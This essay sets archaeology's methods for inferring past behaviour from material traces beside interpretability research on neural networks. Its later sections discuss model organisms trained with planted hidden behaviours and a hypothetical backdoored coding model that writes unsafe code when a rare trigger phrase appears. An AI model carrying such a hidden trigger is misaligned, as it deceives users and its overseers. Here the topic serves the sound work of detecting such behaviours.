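In *Willow Smoke and Dogs' Tails*, Binford (1980) wrote that archaeologists have at best a "static pattern" to work with, meaning where objects lie and which kinds tend to turn up together. The behaviour that produced the pattern is over. Binford compared archaeologists to doctors in the early days of medicine. A doctor can't learn what causes rashes just by comparing them with each other. Somebody has to study the disease itself before a rash can be used for diagnosis. By the same reasoning, archaeologists who only compare sites with other sites won't learn what produced them. They have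 to observe both the behaviour and its residue by living with people who hunt, herd or farm and recording what they throw away, which is called ethnoarchaeology.

Comparing archaeology to medical diagnosis makes it look a little more reliable than it is, because an archaeologist who misinterprets a camp will probably never find out. A doctor can often check a diagnosis later, by a laboratory test or an autopsy, and learns over the years which symptoms are misleading.

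### A term borrowed from sociology

Binford called the theories that would justify this step "middle-range theory", a phrase that the sociologist Robert Merton had coined for something else. Merton (1949), in *On Sociological Theories of the Middle Range*, meant theories that lie between everyday working hypotheses and grand systems that try to explain all of society. One of his models was Pascal's reasoning that if the atmosphere is a sea of air, the pressure should be lower at the top of a mountain than at the bottom, which somebody can check by climbing up. A sociological example is the theory of relative deprivation, which holds that people judge their losses against the losses of those around them. It predicts that after a disaster some badly hit families will feel less deprived than families who lost less, because they can see neighbours who lost even more. Research on disasters confirmed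 this prediction. Merton thought sociology should build up theories of this scope and that a total system was premature.

Binford came to use the term "middle-range theory" mainly for the principles that connect behaviour to physical remains. Raab and Goodyear (1984), in *Middle-Range Theory in Archaeology*, complained that archaeologists now treated it as almost the same thing as the study of how sites form, and warned that this narrowing would hold back theories about culture. Shott (1998), in *Status and Role of Formation Theory in Contemporary Archaeological Practice*, agreed that Binford's meaning differed from Merton's and proposed the plainer name "formation theory".

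The change of meaning matters because Binford's theories help to produce the facts that archaeologists use as evidence, whereas Merton's explain facts that researchers can mostly establish without them. A sociologist can ask families how deprived they feel before having any theory about it, but a heap of broken bones is not evidence of hunting, or of anything else in particular, until someone has a theory of how bones accumulate. If that linking theory is wrong, the error carries over into every test of a larger theory against those "facts".

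Binford's procedure has four steps:

1. Document a causal link, in the present, between some behaviour and the material traces it leaves.
2. Find the signature of the behaviour, meaning a pattern in the traces by which one can recognise it.
3. Look for the signature in an archaeological deposit and, if it is there, infer the behaviour.
4. Evaluate the inference.

The second step is harder than the first. An archaeologist who watches people crack bones for marrow and collects the fragments has documented a link, but the fragments aren't a signature of marrow-cracking if hyenas leave similar ones. Binford therefore also recorded what wolves did to bones in Alaska, and much of his 1981 book *Bones* is about damage by animals. In the same year, C. K. Brain published a comparable study of leopards, hyenas and other carnivores in South Africa. According to Gamble, the two together showed that carnivores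 had accumulated many of the bone deposits that archaeologists had credited to early human hunters.

Binford then went further and argued that early humans, and even Neanderthals, lived largely by scavenging. Other people carried out the fourth step by re-examining the bones and the methods, and they largely rejected his reading of Klasies River Mouth, a large coastal cave in South Africa. A good demonstration that the old link was unreliable had not made the replacement reliable. Gamble remarks that critics could by then accuse Binford of building a new myth about the earliest humans.

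### Caribou in the Brooks Range

Binford did his main fieldwork between 1969 and 1972 with the Nunamiut, Inuit hunters in northern Alaska. It grew out of dissatisfaction with his own earlier argument that sets of Neanderthal stone tools differed because the tools were for different tasks. He decided that this argument had been premature, since nobody knew enough about why one site's contents differ from another's.

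The Nunamiut lived mainly on caribou, and Binford and a group of students studied how they hunted, butchered, stored and ate these animals through all four seasons. Binford concentrated on bones because a caribou skeleton is the same today as it was 20,000 years ago, and the same parts carry a lot of meat, marrow and fat. People vary in what they do with those parts, so if a site has many bones from one part of the body and few from another, human choices are among the possible causes.

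In making those choices, hunters had to consider the animal's condition, which changed with the season, and the need to store meat for the months when the caribou were far away. They might cut up a carcass where it fell, then feed some of it to dogs, eat some and store some for winter. Only scraps remained, some of which a dog had swallowed and vomited. Binford argued that every stage had added information about what people did, even as the bones looked less and less like a caribou. Most archaeologists would have called such material badly preserved.

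Binford also compared the Nunamiut with hunter-gatherers in warmer places. The Nunamiut are "collectors", who send out small parties to get particular foods and bring them back for storage. "Foragers", such as some groups in the Kalahari, move the whole camp to where the food is and mostly gather what they need each day. The two ways of life leave different kinds of site, and some kinds are almost invisible. Binford cites an account of places in the Australian desert where people went to cut wood. Someone walking through the trees would find at most about one chopping tool in every 2,500 square metres, and an excavator digging an ordinary trench would very likely find nothing.

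### What the hunting stand looked like

The Mask site, in the open just outside Anaktuvuk village, was a small hunting stand where men watched for caribou. Binford (1978), in *Dimensional Analysis of Behavior and Site Structure*, recorded what the men did there and then analysed what they left behind.

They spent little time hunting. Gamble describes them chatting, eating, sleeping, playing cards, carving masks to sell, and shooting at targets to pass the time. Binford noted where things fell around the hearths and measured the patterns as if they came from an excavation. The strongest pattern was a set of concentric rings, which the objects' size explained better than their type.

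Someone sitting by a fire lets wood shavings and bone splinters drop to the ground, but throws a big bone over a shoulder or across the hearth because it is in the way. Small debris therefore ends up in a "drop zone" close to the seats and large debris in a "toss zone" further out. A coffee cup follows neither pattern, because its owner puts it down within reach to pick it up later. These patterns have little to do with caribou and follow mostly from how far a seated person can reach and from people not wanting to sit on large bones.

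Archaeologists often assume that things lie where people used them, and that the most common debris shows what a place was for. If an archaeologist made these assumptions and dug up the site knowing nothing about the men, the carving waste and meal remains would suggest a small camp with a craft workshop. The rings would look like separate activity areas, with delicate work near the fire and rougher work further away. The spent cartridges might suggest a kill site, but nobody had fired them at an animal, and there were no slaughtered caribou. The archaeologist would need some luck to work out that the site was a lookout.

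The archaeologist can identify the activities correctly and still mistake the site's causal role. People did carve masks there, but the site helped the village get food because people watched the landscape from it, and watching leaves almost no debris. They carved while they waited, and the rings formed where they sat. Inferring function from the most frequent activity is just as risky in a neural network, where a head that usually attends to an attention sink may matter only when it attends to something else.

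Binford concluded more generally from the site that people's activities, tool organisation, rubbish disposal and use of space can vary separately. The same activity can therefore leave different patterns, and no pattern maps directly to an activity.

Archaeologists have since used the drop and toss zones to interpret much older sites. Texas Beyond History's *The Darl Living Surface* applies them to an ancient camp in Texas where finds were clearly not scattered at random. It interprets spear or dart points, trimmed flakes and stone knives in the drop zone as things people were using, repairing or working on. The Alaskan study is good evidence that people sat at the camp and cleared large rubbish away. It is weaker evidence that someone put a particular knife down meaning to use it again, because the knife might have been lost.

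### Schiffer and the Pompeii premise

Before Binford published the hunting-stand study, Michael Schiffer had attacked the assumption that things lie where people used them. In *Archaeological Context and Systemic Context* (1972), he found the assumption in many archaeologists' work, including Binford's. He asked how often the loss, breakage and abandonment of tools leave what Binford had called in 1964 "a 'fossil' record of the actual operation of an extinct society".

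Schiffer distinguished an object's "systemic context", while people are still using it, from its "archaeological context", after it has dropped out of use. A tool in systemic context goes through procurement, manufacture, use, maintenance and discard, and may go through some of these stages again if someone recycles it. *Primary refuse* is what people throw away where they used it, *secondary refuse* is what they throw away somewhere else, and *de facto refuse* is what they leave behind when they abandon a place. Schiffer proposed that as a settlement grows and people live in it more intensively, fewer things end up where people used them, and almost none do in a modern city, because rubbish gets in the way.

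Counts of discarded objects can therefore mislead archaeologists about how people used them. Someone grinding grain uses one handstone on one slab, but the handstone wears out faster, so a rubbish heap may contain six or eight handstones for every slab. Schiffer also suggested that ritual objects last longer on average than everyday ones. If so, a community could hold ceremonies often and leave very little ritual refuse, and archaeologists might wrongly conclude that ritual was rare there. This might explain some of the difficulty at the top of Hawkes's ladder, although Schiffer offered the idea as a hypothesis for testing.

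In 1981 Binford criticised Schiffer in *Behavioral Archaeology and the Pompeii Premise*. The premise is that archaeologists are trying to recover a moment of past life, as if every site were a Pompeii that was later damaged. Binford thought this was the wrong ideal. Most sites are palimpsests, in which the remains of many episodes lie on top of one another, and some of the agents that contributed to them weren't human. Carrying rubbish out of a house is also part of how a household works, so it doesn't distort the record of that household.

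Binford's criticism is a good one, but it is hard to apply to Schiffer's 1972 paper, which mentions Pompeii as a special case where sudden catastrophe left things in place. It applies better to Schiffer's later work, which described remains as a distorted reflection of past behaviour. Gamble notes that archaeologists divided over whether to strip away later disturbance or treat it as information. In practice the same excavator often has to do both. For example, an excavator studying how a family arranged its house has to discount what dogs disturbed, but needs the same disturbance as evidence of whether the family kept dogs.

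*A Behavioral Archaeologist Responds* (Schiffer 2011) described the two programmes as having similar goals, though Binford wrote mostly about mobile hunter-gatherers and Schiffer mostly about settled communities. Schiffer conceded that Binford's phrase had apparently prevailed, but complained that it lumped together things that need separate treatment. Schiffer instead used "correlates" for the connections between behaviour and material things while people are using them, and "c-transforms" and "n-transforms" for the cultural and natural processes that carry things into the ground and change them there. For example, a potter's wheel might leave grooves in a pot, a villager might sweep the broken pieces outside, and a flood might carry them downstream into a ditch. An argument from a sherd back to the potter depends on all three links, and each needs its own evidence.

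### Meaning and context

Binford and Schiffer both wanted links that hold across many societies. Ian Hodder and the "postprocessual" archaeologists, who became prominent in the 1980s, doubted that many such links existed. They argued that people act on what things mean to them, and that meanings differ between societies. In fieldwork published as *Symbols in Action* (1982), Hodder connected how Nuba communities in Sudan dealt with refuse to their ideas about dirt and purity. If that is right, the size of a settlement alone doesn't determine how far people carry their rubbish, because what counts as rubbish depends partly on belief. Hodder's *Reading the Past* (1986) set out a "contextual archaeology", in which archaeologists work out what an object meant from its associations with other objects in the same setting.

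Michael Shanks and Christopher Tilley were more dismissive. In *Social Theory and Archaeology* they wrote that no amount of "so-called 'middle-range' empiricism" would overcome the separation of past from present. In *Hermeneutics, dialectics and archaeology* they argued that interpreting things like pottery designs or animal bones requires some prior understanding of the society in which they worked as symbols. Polly Wiessner was milder. In *Beyond Willow Smoke and Dogs' Tails* (1982), a reply to Binford, she argued that hunter-gatherers organise themselves around other people as well as food, so their relations with one another should show up in the layout of sites, the exchange of goods and the style of artefacts. She still expected to make predictions about material remains, so she was calling for more linking theories.

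Two later writers found the rival approaches closer than the rhetoric suggested. In *Method in Archaeology*, Kosso (1991) compared Binford's approach with Hodder's and concluded that they present "very much the same methodological picture". In *Middle-Range Theory, Behavioral Archaeology, and Postempiricist Philosophy of Science in Archaeology*, Tschauner (1996) went further and argued that postprocessualists tacitly rely on middle-range principles whenever they make an inference, so their interpretations have the same kind of justification as the ones they criticise.

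Suppose an archaeologist finds a pig's skull under the floor of a house and argues that pigs had a special meaning for the people who lived there. The argument may draw on where else pigs appear at the site and which other animals never turn up indoors. It also depends on a person having put the skull there. If a flood washed it in or a dog buried it, there is no meaning to interpret, and ruling out floods and dogs is ordinary middle-range work. Kosso and Tschauner seem right about the form of the reasoning, but there is still a real disagreement about how widely a link found in one place holds elsewhere. Someone who studies floods expects them to behave alike in Sudan and Texas, but nobody should expect pigs to have the same symbolic meaning in both places.

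### Is the argument circular?

Critics also said that the procedure was logically flawed. Christopher Pierce's *A Critique of Middle-Range Theory in Archaeology* (1989) is the best-known statement of the case against it. Stripped down, the reasoning under attack goes like this:

1. Among people alive today, behaviour *B* leaves trace *T*.
2. The connection between *B* and *T* also held in the past.
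3. This ancient site has *T*.
4. So the people there probably did *B*.

The second premise, the uniformity assumption, is the problem, because nobody observed the connection in the past. Defending it by saying that the ancient people were hunters who lived much as the Nunamiut do assumes an answer to the question the archaeologist set out to investigate. If the only evidence for that resemblance comes from remains already interpreted by analogy with the Nunamiut, the argument is circular, and every site will seem to confirm it because no site could count against it.

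Whether an inference is circular in this way depends on why its link holds. The drop zone works because of gravity and the length of human arms, which archaeologists can measure from skeletons without any theory about rubbish. Similarly, the food value of a caribou's leg depends on caribou anatomy. For links like these, the second premise has support that doesn't come from anyone's interpretation of the site, so the inference isn't circular.

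The uniformity assumption is also easy to overstate. In a 1965 paper on geology, Stephen Jay Gould distinguished the claim that natural laws have stayed the same from the claim that conditions and rates have. Geologists have to assume the first, but they can test the second. Archaeologists learned the difference from radiocarbon dating. Early users of the method assumed that the proportion of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere had been constant. Then researchers dated wood whose age they already knew from counting tree rings, and found that old samples came out too young, in some periods by several centuries, because that proportion had changed even though the rate of radioactive decay had not. They could discover this only because counting rings doesn't depend on carbon, and they could then correct the dates.

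The charge has more force against links that depend on people's decisions. Binford measured how much food each part of a caribou provides, and those measurements are about as reliable as anything in archaeology. To interpret a site from them, archaeologists usually assume that hunters carry the most valuable parts home and leave the poorest behind. A deposit of poor parts then suggests a kill site, and a deposit of good parts suggests a camp. The assumption is reasonable for hungry people with heavy loads. But if an archaeologist then concludes that these hunters were efficient because they brought the best parts to camp, the argument is circular, since the site was identified as a camp only by assuming that they were efficient.

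Independence therefore has to be judged claim by claim. A linking theory is independent of a claim if researchers can establish the theory without assuming the claim, and would still have reason to believe the theory if the claim were false. In the caribou example, the assumption about transport is independent of a claim about what season people camped there, but not of a claim about how well they chose their loads. If the archaeologist had identified the camp from its hearths and shelters, the bones could have counted as evidence of efficiency, because they could also have indicated inefficiency.

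Independence gives archaeologists a chance to find out whether a link is true, but it doesn't make the link true. The early radiocarbon dates were independent of archaeologists' theories about prehistory and were still wrong. Independence also comes in degrees, since two arguments that look separate may share a premise. If two excavators both assume that hunters never share meat with neighbouring camps, they haven't confirmed each other's results on that point. Even without circular reasoning, analogies between present and past peoples can be stronger or weaker, and the philosopher Alison Wylie has examined what makes them so.

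Hawkes's ladder is partly a ranking of how much independent support each kind of link between remains and behaviour can get. Links to technique depend largely on how stone fractures and clay hardens, and links to diet depend a good deal on anatomy, so there is plenty of evidence for both from outside the site. There is much less for links to religious belief, and what there is usually depends on the very customs in question. The ranking can change, because a new source of outside evidence can make inferences on a higher rung safer.

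The search for induction heads in large models closely follows Binford's steps, with behaviour on repeated random tokens as the signature. Concluding that the mechanism known from small models also produces this behaviour in large ones requires a uniformity assumption. As with the caribou, some of the support for this assumption comes from outside the case, since attention works by the same formula in both. But a large model has many more parts that could produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism.

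It is just as easy to reason in a circle about neural networks. Someone might label an attention head "the copying head" because it attends to earlier occurrences of a token, then cite that same attention pattern as evidence that the model relies on copying. The label adds no evidence, but they could test the claim by predicting which natural texts the model will get wrong without the head, and then removing it.

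## What makes a linking argument strong?

A successful prediction about an attention head is weak evidence if it would have succeeded whatever the head was for. Archaeologists have met this problem mostly in analogies, because many of their linking arguments compare something ancient with something better known. Lyman and O'Brien (2001), in *The Direct Historical Approach, Analogical Reasoning, and Theory in Americanist Archaeology*, call the better-known thing the *source* and the ancient one the *subject*. If the subject is a flint whose use nobody saw, the source might be a similar flint that a living craftsman uses to scrape hides. The archaeologist infers from their visible similarities that the ancient flint was also used to scrape hides.

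Some early analogies in archaeology were very bad. Wylie (1985), in *The Reaction against Analogy*, describes lectures from 1906 in which W. J. Sollas matched Ice Age cultures of Europe with living peoples, for example the Magdalenians with the Inuit. Sollas supposed that stronger peoples had driven the ancient ones to the edges of the world, where their descendants still lived as before. He assumed the resemblance that the comparison had to establish. By 1980 the archaeologist Richard Gould was calling analogy "an idea whose time is gone" and wanted to reason instead from the ecological limits that every species faces. Wylie replied that this is also an analogy, between people and other animals, and that archaeologists would do better to learn which analogies to trust.

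### Shared features and shared causes

A *formal* analogy infers that two things which are alike in some features are probably alike in another. A *relational* analogy relies on a connection between the features, ideally a causal one. Suppose an ancient blade has the same colour and edge angle as a modern knife. Only the angle is a reason to think the blade was a knife, because it affects how well the blade cuts and the colour doesn't. A simple count of similarities would give the two equal weight. With artefacts, function usually affects shape as well, because people choose a shape to suit a task.

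Formal analogies still vary in quality, and Wylie gives criteria for judging them:

- how many features the source and subject share, weighed against their differences
- how many sources, and how varied, show the shared features together with the inferred one
- how much the conclusion claims, compared with what the premises establish.

In Wylie's view, these criteria work because meeting them is indirect evidence of a causal connection. If wooden, bone and metal tools from unrelated workshops all share a shape and a use, the shape probably has something to do with the use. To establish the connection, archaeologists investigate both sides of the analogy. On the source side, they study whether form depends on function, and under what conditions. On the subject side, they check whether those conditions could have held at the ancient site, and look for other traces that the proposed function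 would have left.

### Potters' tools without pots

Cailup Curren's *Potential Interpretations of “Stone Gorget” Function* (1977) is a good example of work on one side only. Gorgets are polished pieces of stone from eastern North America, named by archaeologists after an ornament worn at the throat. Curren proposed that they were potters' tools, like the "ribs" that modern potters use to shape and smooth clay. Both are thin, with a hole in the middle and curved edges that are bevelled or serrated. Modern ribs are never stone, but Curren pointed out that potters make them from wood, metal and bone, and choose them mainly for their shape. The argument is therefore strong on the formal criteria, and it also has a relational element, since a rib's shape determines how well it works.

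Starna (1979), in *A Comment on Curren's “Potential Interpretations of ‘Stone Gorget’ Function”*, thought it was risky to infer function from shape. Archaeologists find pear-shaped stones that they call plummets and usually take for net sinkers or hunting weights. A surveyor might take one for a surveyor's plummet and ask why it was made of stone, and an archaeologist might take a surveyor's brass plummet for a net sinker.

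Starna then checked where gorgets come from. Many come from sites that are older than pottery or have no sign of pottery-making, so the people there can't have made them as potters' tools. No amount of further research on ribs would have revealed this. (It remains possible that some later potter picked up an old gorget and used it on a pot, but that is a much smaller claim than Curren's.)

### The rooms at Broken K

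James Hill (1970) did more on the subject side in *Broken K Pueblo*, his study of a ruined thirteenth-century village of about 95 rooms in Arizona. The larger rooms, from about 6.5 to 33.5 square metres, generally had firepits and stone-lined bins for grinding corn. The smaller ones had almost nothing in them, and a few others had features such as benches and wall niches. Hopi and Zuni villages have three similar kinds of room, for living, storage and ceremonies, and Hill inferred that the ancient rooms had the same uses.

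This analogy has some historical support, because the Hopi and Zuni belong to the same Pueblo tradition as the people of Broken K. Lyman and O'Brien distinguish comparisons between unrelated societies from cases like this one, where the source culture descends from the one being studied. Descent is a reason to expect similar customs, but customs change, so Hill also looked for traces that each use should have left.

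Storage was the hardest use to test. A small, empty room could have been a storeroom, but it could also have been a room that people cleared out before leaving. Hill therefore examined pollen, which clings to harvested crops. Most samples from the small rooms had more than 43 grains of pollen from plants that people had probably brought in, while samples from the living rooms generally had 42 or fewer. Corn and squash pollen followed the same pattern. Hill and Hevly had presented this use of pollen as tentative in *Pollen at Broken K Pueblo* (1968).

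A statistical test showed that chance would produce such an uneven distribution less than once in a thousand times. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but that alone does not establish storage, because people might have swept their living rooms and not the small rooms. However, the living rooms had more pollen from plants of the goosefoot and amaranth groups than the small rooms did, and sweeping would not have removed only the corn pollen. The pollen is therefore fairly good evidence of storage.

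The seeds are less helpful. Hill found 233 in living rooms and 109 in storerooms, which seems to be the opposite of what we would expect if the storerooms were used for storage. He suggested that people stored seeds in jars and spilled them when they took them out to grind. This is plausible, but if more seeds in the storerooms would also have counted as evidence of storage, neither result can support that conclusion.

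Other results went against the analogy. The Hopi use a great deal of corn pollen in ceremonies, yet the ceremonial rooms at Broken K had little pollen from any domestic plant. Hill wondered whether the villagers had relied more on wild food. Supposed food-preparation areas also lacked the expected plant remains. Wylie regards this failure as one of the study's most valuable results, because it cast doubt on the unquestioned assumption that the ancient villagers got their food in much the same way as modern ones.

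Wylie's criticism of Hill is the reverse of Starna's criticism of Curren. Hill relied largely on common sense for the source side, such as the assumption that people want light and space for cooking. He also guessed that the pollen fell to the floor from crops as people stacked them and as they dried. Someone could test this by storing freshly picked corn in a small room and sampling the floor a few months later.

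### The baton from Hohle Fels

In 2015, excavators at Hohle Fels, a cave in southwestern Germany, found 13 pieces of worked mammoth ivory, and later two more fragments of the same object. Together they formed a nearly complete baton about 20 centimetres long, with four holes in a row. The holes are 7 or 9 millimetres wide, and the maker cut six spiral grooves inside each one with a sharp stone. The baton is between 35,000 and 40,000 years old.

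Archaeologists already knew of many perforated batons, most of them reindeer antler with a single smooth hole. Some had proposed that people used them to straighten spear shafts or work leather. But many batons have engravings, and many archaeologists had long treated them as art, ritual objects or symbols of power. Researchers also took the spiral grooves on some batons for symbolic markings. In 1983, excavators found a very similar four-holed baton at Geißenklösterle, a cave two kilometres away, and the head of that excavation thought it was some kind of artwork. The excavator of three batons at Vogelherd in 1931 had called one a gorget and another a bullroarer, an instrument that hums when whirled on a cord.

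Conard and Rots (2024), in *Rope making in the Aurignacian of Central Europe*, suspected that the grooves were there because people fed something through the holes. They used residues, wear and replicas to test whether the baton was a tool for making rope.

The residues only weakly suggest that the baton was used to make rope. In the *Supplementary Materials for Rope making in the Aurignacian of Central Europe* (2024), Conard and Rots counted 50 plant fibres on six microscope slides from the baton (about 8 per slide) and 31 on nine slides of sediment (about 3.5 per slide). Some of the baton's fibres came with plant tissue, which is a better sign of use than fibres alone. But even sediment from a layer without human remains contained fibres, and cleaning after the excavation had removed most of the residue. Stone tools nearby also had plant fibres on them. If people were working plants at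 that spot, an ornament dropped there could have picked up fibres too. Conard and Rots concluded that the residues did not provide "sufficiently convincing evidence" of rope-making.

Conard and Rots found no wear on the Hohle Fels baton beyond manufacturing marks, and suggested that people had used it little or not at all. The grooves of the Geißenklösterle baton are heavily worn, in a way they think fits fibre-working, but they could examine it only at low magnification because it is weathered and fragile. Both batons broke at the hole furthest from the handle. Conard and Rots suggest that pressure during use may have caused the breaks, though a fall or the weight of the soil could also have caused them.

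The researchers experimented with replicas of the baton in wood, bone, warthog ivory and bronze. Pulling material through a single hole did not help with deer sinew, flax, hemp or nettles, but it worked well with cattail, a tall marsh plant. To make thick rope, helpers twisted cattail leaves into strands and fed each strand through its own hole. Another person then slid the baton along the strands, which wound together behind it because of their twist. Four or five people typically made five metres of strong rope in ten minutes.

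Cattail was probably available, because cattail-type pollen occurs in the layers above the baton's, though nobody has yet studied pollen from the baton's own layer. Curren left out this kind of check.

The grooves, which prompted the rope hypothesis, are more of a problem. The main paper says they help to break down the leaves, orient the fibres and hold the twist. The supplement confirms that they help to maintain a twist when someone makes a single strand. But for the four-hole method, which is the most impressive demonstration of the hypothesis, it says the grooves have "no true functional relevance" and would be decorative. It adds that a much simpler tool would also work.

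### Could use, did use, made for

Three claims about the baton need different evidence:

1. People could have used it to make rope. The replicas establish this almost beyond doubt. Another experimenter made rope from leather strips with a similar replica, so the tool isn't even limited to plants.
2. People did use it to make rope. For the Hohle Fels baton the evidence is poor, since it has no wear and its fibres are ambiguous. For the Geißenklösterle baton there is good evidence of heavy use on something abrasive, and somewhat weaker evidence that this was fibre.
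3. Somebody made it for making rope. The best support is that people in two caves carved the same unusual arrangement of four grooved holes, and that one set of grooves wore down in use.

An unused baton can still be a rope-making tool, because the maker may have copied earlier batons that worked. Someone could also have carved a ritual object that other people later used for rope. A baton might even be both a tool and a symbol, with decorative grooves that imitate the twist of a rope. So finding a practical use for the batons doesn't refute the older interpretation, but it removes much of the reason for assuming they had none.

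Showing that an attention head copies on random tokens establishes only what the network could use the head for, not its causal role or the function it was selected for.

### How much a trace is worth

Evidence can fit a function well and still leave it improbable. Let $F$ be the claim that people used an object to make rope, $R$ the claim that they used it for something else, and $T$ a trace on the object. Bayes' rule gives the odds after finding the trace:

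$$\frac{P(F\mid T)}{P(R\mid T)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(T\mid F)}{P(T\mid R)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the trace is under each claim. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the odds of rope-making start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

| Trace | Chance if used for rope | Chance if used for something else | Likelihood ratio | Probability of rope afterwards |
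|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant fibres on the object | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| A distinctive pattern of wear | 0.9 | 0.03 | 30 | 88% |

Both traces are equally likely if the rope hypothesis is true. The wear is far better evidence because other uses would hardly ever produce it. A trace supports a function only to the extent that rival functions fail to predict it. An archaeologist who reports that some fibres are "consistent with" rope-making has addressed how likely the fibres are under rope-making (0.9), but not how likely they are under other uses (0.6).

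The formula also shows when more similarities help. Five traces with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise the probability from 20% to about 65% if they were independent under both claims. If all five came from somebody working plants nearby, together they would be little more evidence than one trace. The thinness, curve and bevel of a gorget may likewise come from a single decision about its shape.

Overlooking one alternative explanation can greatly weaken an inference. The figure of 0.03 is an average over everything else people might have done with the object. Suppose the archaeologist has overlooked an activity that accounts for a tenth of those other possibilities and would leave the same wear 90% of the time. The average rises to about 0.12, and the 88% falls to 66%.

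In real cases nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but source-side work can narrow them down. Researchers can use replicas for many tasks, including tasks they don't believe in, and record how often each one leaves the trace. Blind tests then show how well analysts can tell the results apart. The experiments at Hohle Fels mostly test what a baton can do, but estimating the likelihood ratio also requires knowing what a shaft-straightener or a much-handled ritual object would look like.

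### Sources and subjects in neural networks

When a claim is about a neural network, the subject is the network under study and the sources are networks that researchers understand better. Some are toy models, small enough that researchers can trace a mechanism in the weights. Others are "model organisms", which researchers train to show a chosen behaviour.

Induction heads were first identified in small models, which are the source side of the linking argument. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a head in a large model works the same way, and tests it on a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once. An induction head will attend to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is 49 positions back. But a head that always attends 49 positions back will pass the same test without matching any tokens. The researcher can distinguish the two by repeating sequences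 of several lengths, because only the induction head will attend to the right token at every length.

A proposed function is also doubtful if something it requires is missing, just as finding gorgets where nobody made pots would count against their being potters' tools. The induction mechanism depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so a first-layer head in a standard transformer can't be using it, however well it scores. For a head in a later layer, the researcher can look for the previous-token head and check whether the copying stops without it. If it does, the formal analogy becomes a relational one.

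Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify applying a claim about one model to another. Trott proposes five ways mechanisms might correspond: they meet the same functional criteria, develop at similar points in training, sit in similar positions, interact with other components in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of the weights. By Wylie's standard, similar position or timing is a formal resemblance until someone explains why it goes with a particular operation, while interaction with other components is closer to the mechanism itself.

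Trott also compared training runs that began from different random weights. In larger models, attention to the previous token emerged earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. A trend like this supports predictions about another model better than a match between two models does, but it still needs an explanation. Trott argues that the field will progress by connecting the design of models to the mechanisms that emerge in them.

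Model organisms are more like the replica batons, because researchers know what behaviour they put in. *How to train your model organism* (2026) points out that people who test interpretability methods on model organisms assume these are representative enough of deployed models. It warns that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities and make its output less natural, and proposes checking for both problems as well as for the intended behaviour.

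There is good evidence that the assumption can fail. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 model organisms, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to those of the models they were finetuned from, using text unrelated to the finetuning. The differences carried such clear traces of the finetuning that an AI agent using interpretability tools could identify its purpose, and did so significantly better than agents without access to the model's internals. The researchers concluded that the traces were artificially strong and that training on more varied data would probably leave much weaker ones.

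Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters by building 61 model organisms from two models of about a billion parameters, using seven training techniques. How easily interpretability methods could detect the behaviour depended strongly on the training objective, the behaviour, the architecture and how the researchers generated the data. Large differences remained even after they controlled for how strongly each organism showed the behaviour. The organisms were often harder to interpret when the researchers mixed the data used to train in the behaviour into a more realistic stage of training.

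Model organisms can still be useful despite these results, because whether a difference between source and subject matters depends on the question. Conard and Rots made some replicas from bone, which is harder than ivory, and shaped them with metal tools. These differences hardly affect whether a four-holed baton can make rope, but they would matter a great deal in a study of how quickly the grooves wear down. Similarly, a narrowly trained model organism can show that a method can detect a planted behaviour, but it is a poor guide to how often the method would miss one in a deployed model. Finding no trace of such a behaviour in a deployed model is therefore weak evidence that it is absent.

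A fine-tuned model comes directly from its base model, so the base model is a better source of evidence about its parts than an unrelated network of the same size. Researchers still have to check that a part does the same thing in both models, because attention heads can change what they do during training.

Different sources can inform different parts of an inference, so no single source has to resemble the subject in every way. Wylie takes an example from Richard Gould, who thought that very early humans may have lacked fire and so could not safely carry meat back to a camp. Modern hunter-gatherers are a poor guide to that part of early human life. Living carnivores may be a better one, though they are less useful for understanding human cooperation. Similarly, a researcher could use a toy model to learn how a network might copy a name, and a model organism to learn how a hidden behaviour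 affects activations, without claiming that the deployed model is much like either.

### Where the two kinds of evidence differ

Networks are far easier to experiment on than ancient objects. Whatever the cleaning removed from the Hohle Fels baton is gone, but researchers with a model's weights can copy it exactly, record every activation and experiment on the copies, so they can test a linking argument on the subject itself. With the training data and enough computing power, they can also repeat its training. (Outside researchers often have neither the weights nor the training data of commercial models, so in practice this advantage belongs mainly to the companies that build them.)

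However, a network's parts have no users in the ordinary sense. Hill knew what people are like, so he could reason that people who grind corn want light. But the output of an attention head goes to some other part of the network, whose function may be as unclear as the head's own.

Running a trained network normally leaves its weights unchanged, so they show no equivalent of use-wear that could distinguish a part that matters on every input from one that never matters. In this respect, a trained network is like the Hohle Fels baton, which has marks from its manufacture but none from use.

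Interpretability also has no long record of known cases. Archaeologists can draw on centuries of written descriptions of potters, hunters and builders, and can still watch some at work. Researchers know the function of few network parts independently of the methods under test, and most of those parts are in toy models or were put there on purpose. The known cases also go out of date, because developers change the design of their models every few years. A researcher who had learned from older models that an inactive head attends to the first token could easily misinterpret a gated head, which can be inactive without attending there.

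## What can be read from a network's weights alone?

A network's weights don't show which parts have been used, but they determine what the network would do on any input. A record of activations covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Suppose a coding model writes safe programs unless the prompt contains one rare phrase. A million ordinary prompts would probably not reveal this, but the mechanism must be somewhere in the weights.

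Structure can also be strong evidence of function because some structures rarely arise by accident. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that researchers could find "meaningful algorithms in the weights" by studying the connections between neurons. If a part has the connections an engineer would choose for some computation, and hardly anything else would produce them, they are evidence that the part is for that computation, just as a distinctive pattern of wear is evidence of how an object was used.

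### Where a head looks and what it writes

An attention head is the easiest part of a transformer to read in this way. Its $W_{QK}$ weights (where it looks) and $W_{OV}$ weights (what it writes) both act on vectors, which mean nothing to a human reader. Elhage and colleagues translated them with the model's embedding $W_E$ and unembedding $W_U$, the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into next-token scores. Multiplying these together gives two tables:

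- The QK table, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, shows how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token.
- The OV table, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, is the kind that Elhelo and Geva read, with the effect of each attended token on every next-token score.

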